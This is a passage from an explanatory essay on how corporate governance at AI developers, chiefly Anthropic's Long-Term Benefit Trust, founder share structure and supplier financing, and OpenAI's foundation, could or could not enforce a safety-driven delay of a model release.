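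Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic designed it to keep the company to its mission when the mission conflicts with profit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the power to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

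The founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single share, which has no claim on profits and which new stock can't dilute. It decides who fills the other three board seats and most other shareholder questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Giving them away won't reduce the founders' control, but it will reduce what they personally lose from a delay.

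Suppliers that own large stakes have no general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry the same rights to profits as ordinary shares. Employees hold another class of shares, which lets them vote on a few matters.

The trust is strongest against outside investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier version of its rules, which allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both groups own a lot of stock, so they might be tempted to if the trust insisted on an expensive delay, though they may also care more about safety than ordinary investors do.

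A vacant board seat can also weaken the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum writer loops (2026) noted that one of the four seats the trust fills was empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie.

Outsiders would struggle to make Anthropic respect the trust. Sharma reports that a shareholder or group can sue to enforce its terms only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. The founders' special share doesn't count toward the total. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in shares without general votes. By a rough count, 10% of the rest is about as many shares as the 1.127 billion, worth $94 billion, that Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold in the public offering. New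 York City's comptroller would have to put more than a quarter of the pension money he oversees into Anthropic to qualify. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the terms, but an outsider might want to sue those same parties.

The trust's main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to stop a release. Trustees who opposed a release would have to persuade the board or replace directors, and the new board could then instruct the chief executive. They would also need to know enough about the danger to act. The current trustees are a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

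### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can stop a release more directly. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all directors of the business. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

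The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake then worth $130 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees face no such trade-off. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the new structure began, so the people reviewing a decision had often helped to make it. Legal power over directors also isn't enough if the staff refuse to accept the result, as OpenAI's nonprofit board learned when it removed Altman in 2023.

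### Why votes don't replace money

Anthropic prepared to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Shareholders who dislike a delay can't remove the founders, but they can decline to buy new shares. Even after the listing, Anthropic's cash of about $248 billion covers just over a quarter of its purchase and lease obligations, so it still depends on sales or new funding.

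Contracts can also give suppliers influence that their shares don't. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss those targets, it might lose the money when it needed it most. Broadcom's $42 billion of potential financing carries 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid immediately. Deferring the interest would make a short pause easier to finance but leave Anthropic with a larger bill later. If it borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion.

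The November share sale reduced this dependence slightly. Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash, so Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it. Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A developer that expects to need more money may still avoid upsetting its funders, even without a threat.

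### Careful and careless founders

Managers who face little pressure from shareholders can be careless or careful. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), studied US companies after new state laws protected them from hostile takeovers. The companies paid their workers more, opened and closed fewer factories, and became less productive. An AI executive shielded from shareholders might likewise avoid difficult safety work, or spend freely on a personal ambition to build the most powerful model.

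Evidence from banks points the other way. Daniel Ferreira and colleagues measured how hard it was for shareholders to remove a bank's managers in 2003. Banks with better-protected managers were less likely to need a government bailout in 2008 and 2009. This is consistent with the poor record of banks with shareholder-friendly boards, but neither result proves that protection from shareholders made managers careful.

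Investors don't seem to demand much compensation for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that a developer can protect its founders from shareholders without losing access to capital. They don't show that founder control improves results, because founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control.

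How founders use that protection depends on what they want. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which received a D for safety, while Anthropic's founders lead one of the two developers with the highest grade. Anthropic's record is mixed. The trust gained the right to elect most of the board in the same month the company dropped its promise to pause training. Nine months later, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.
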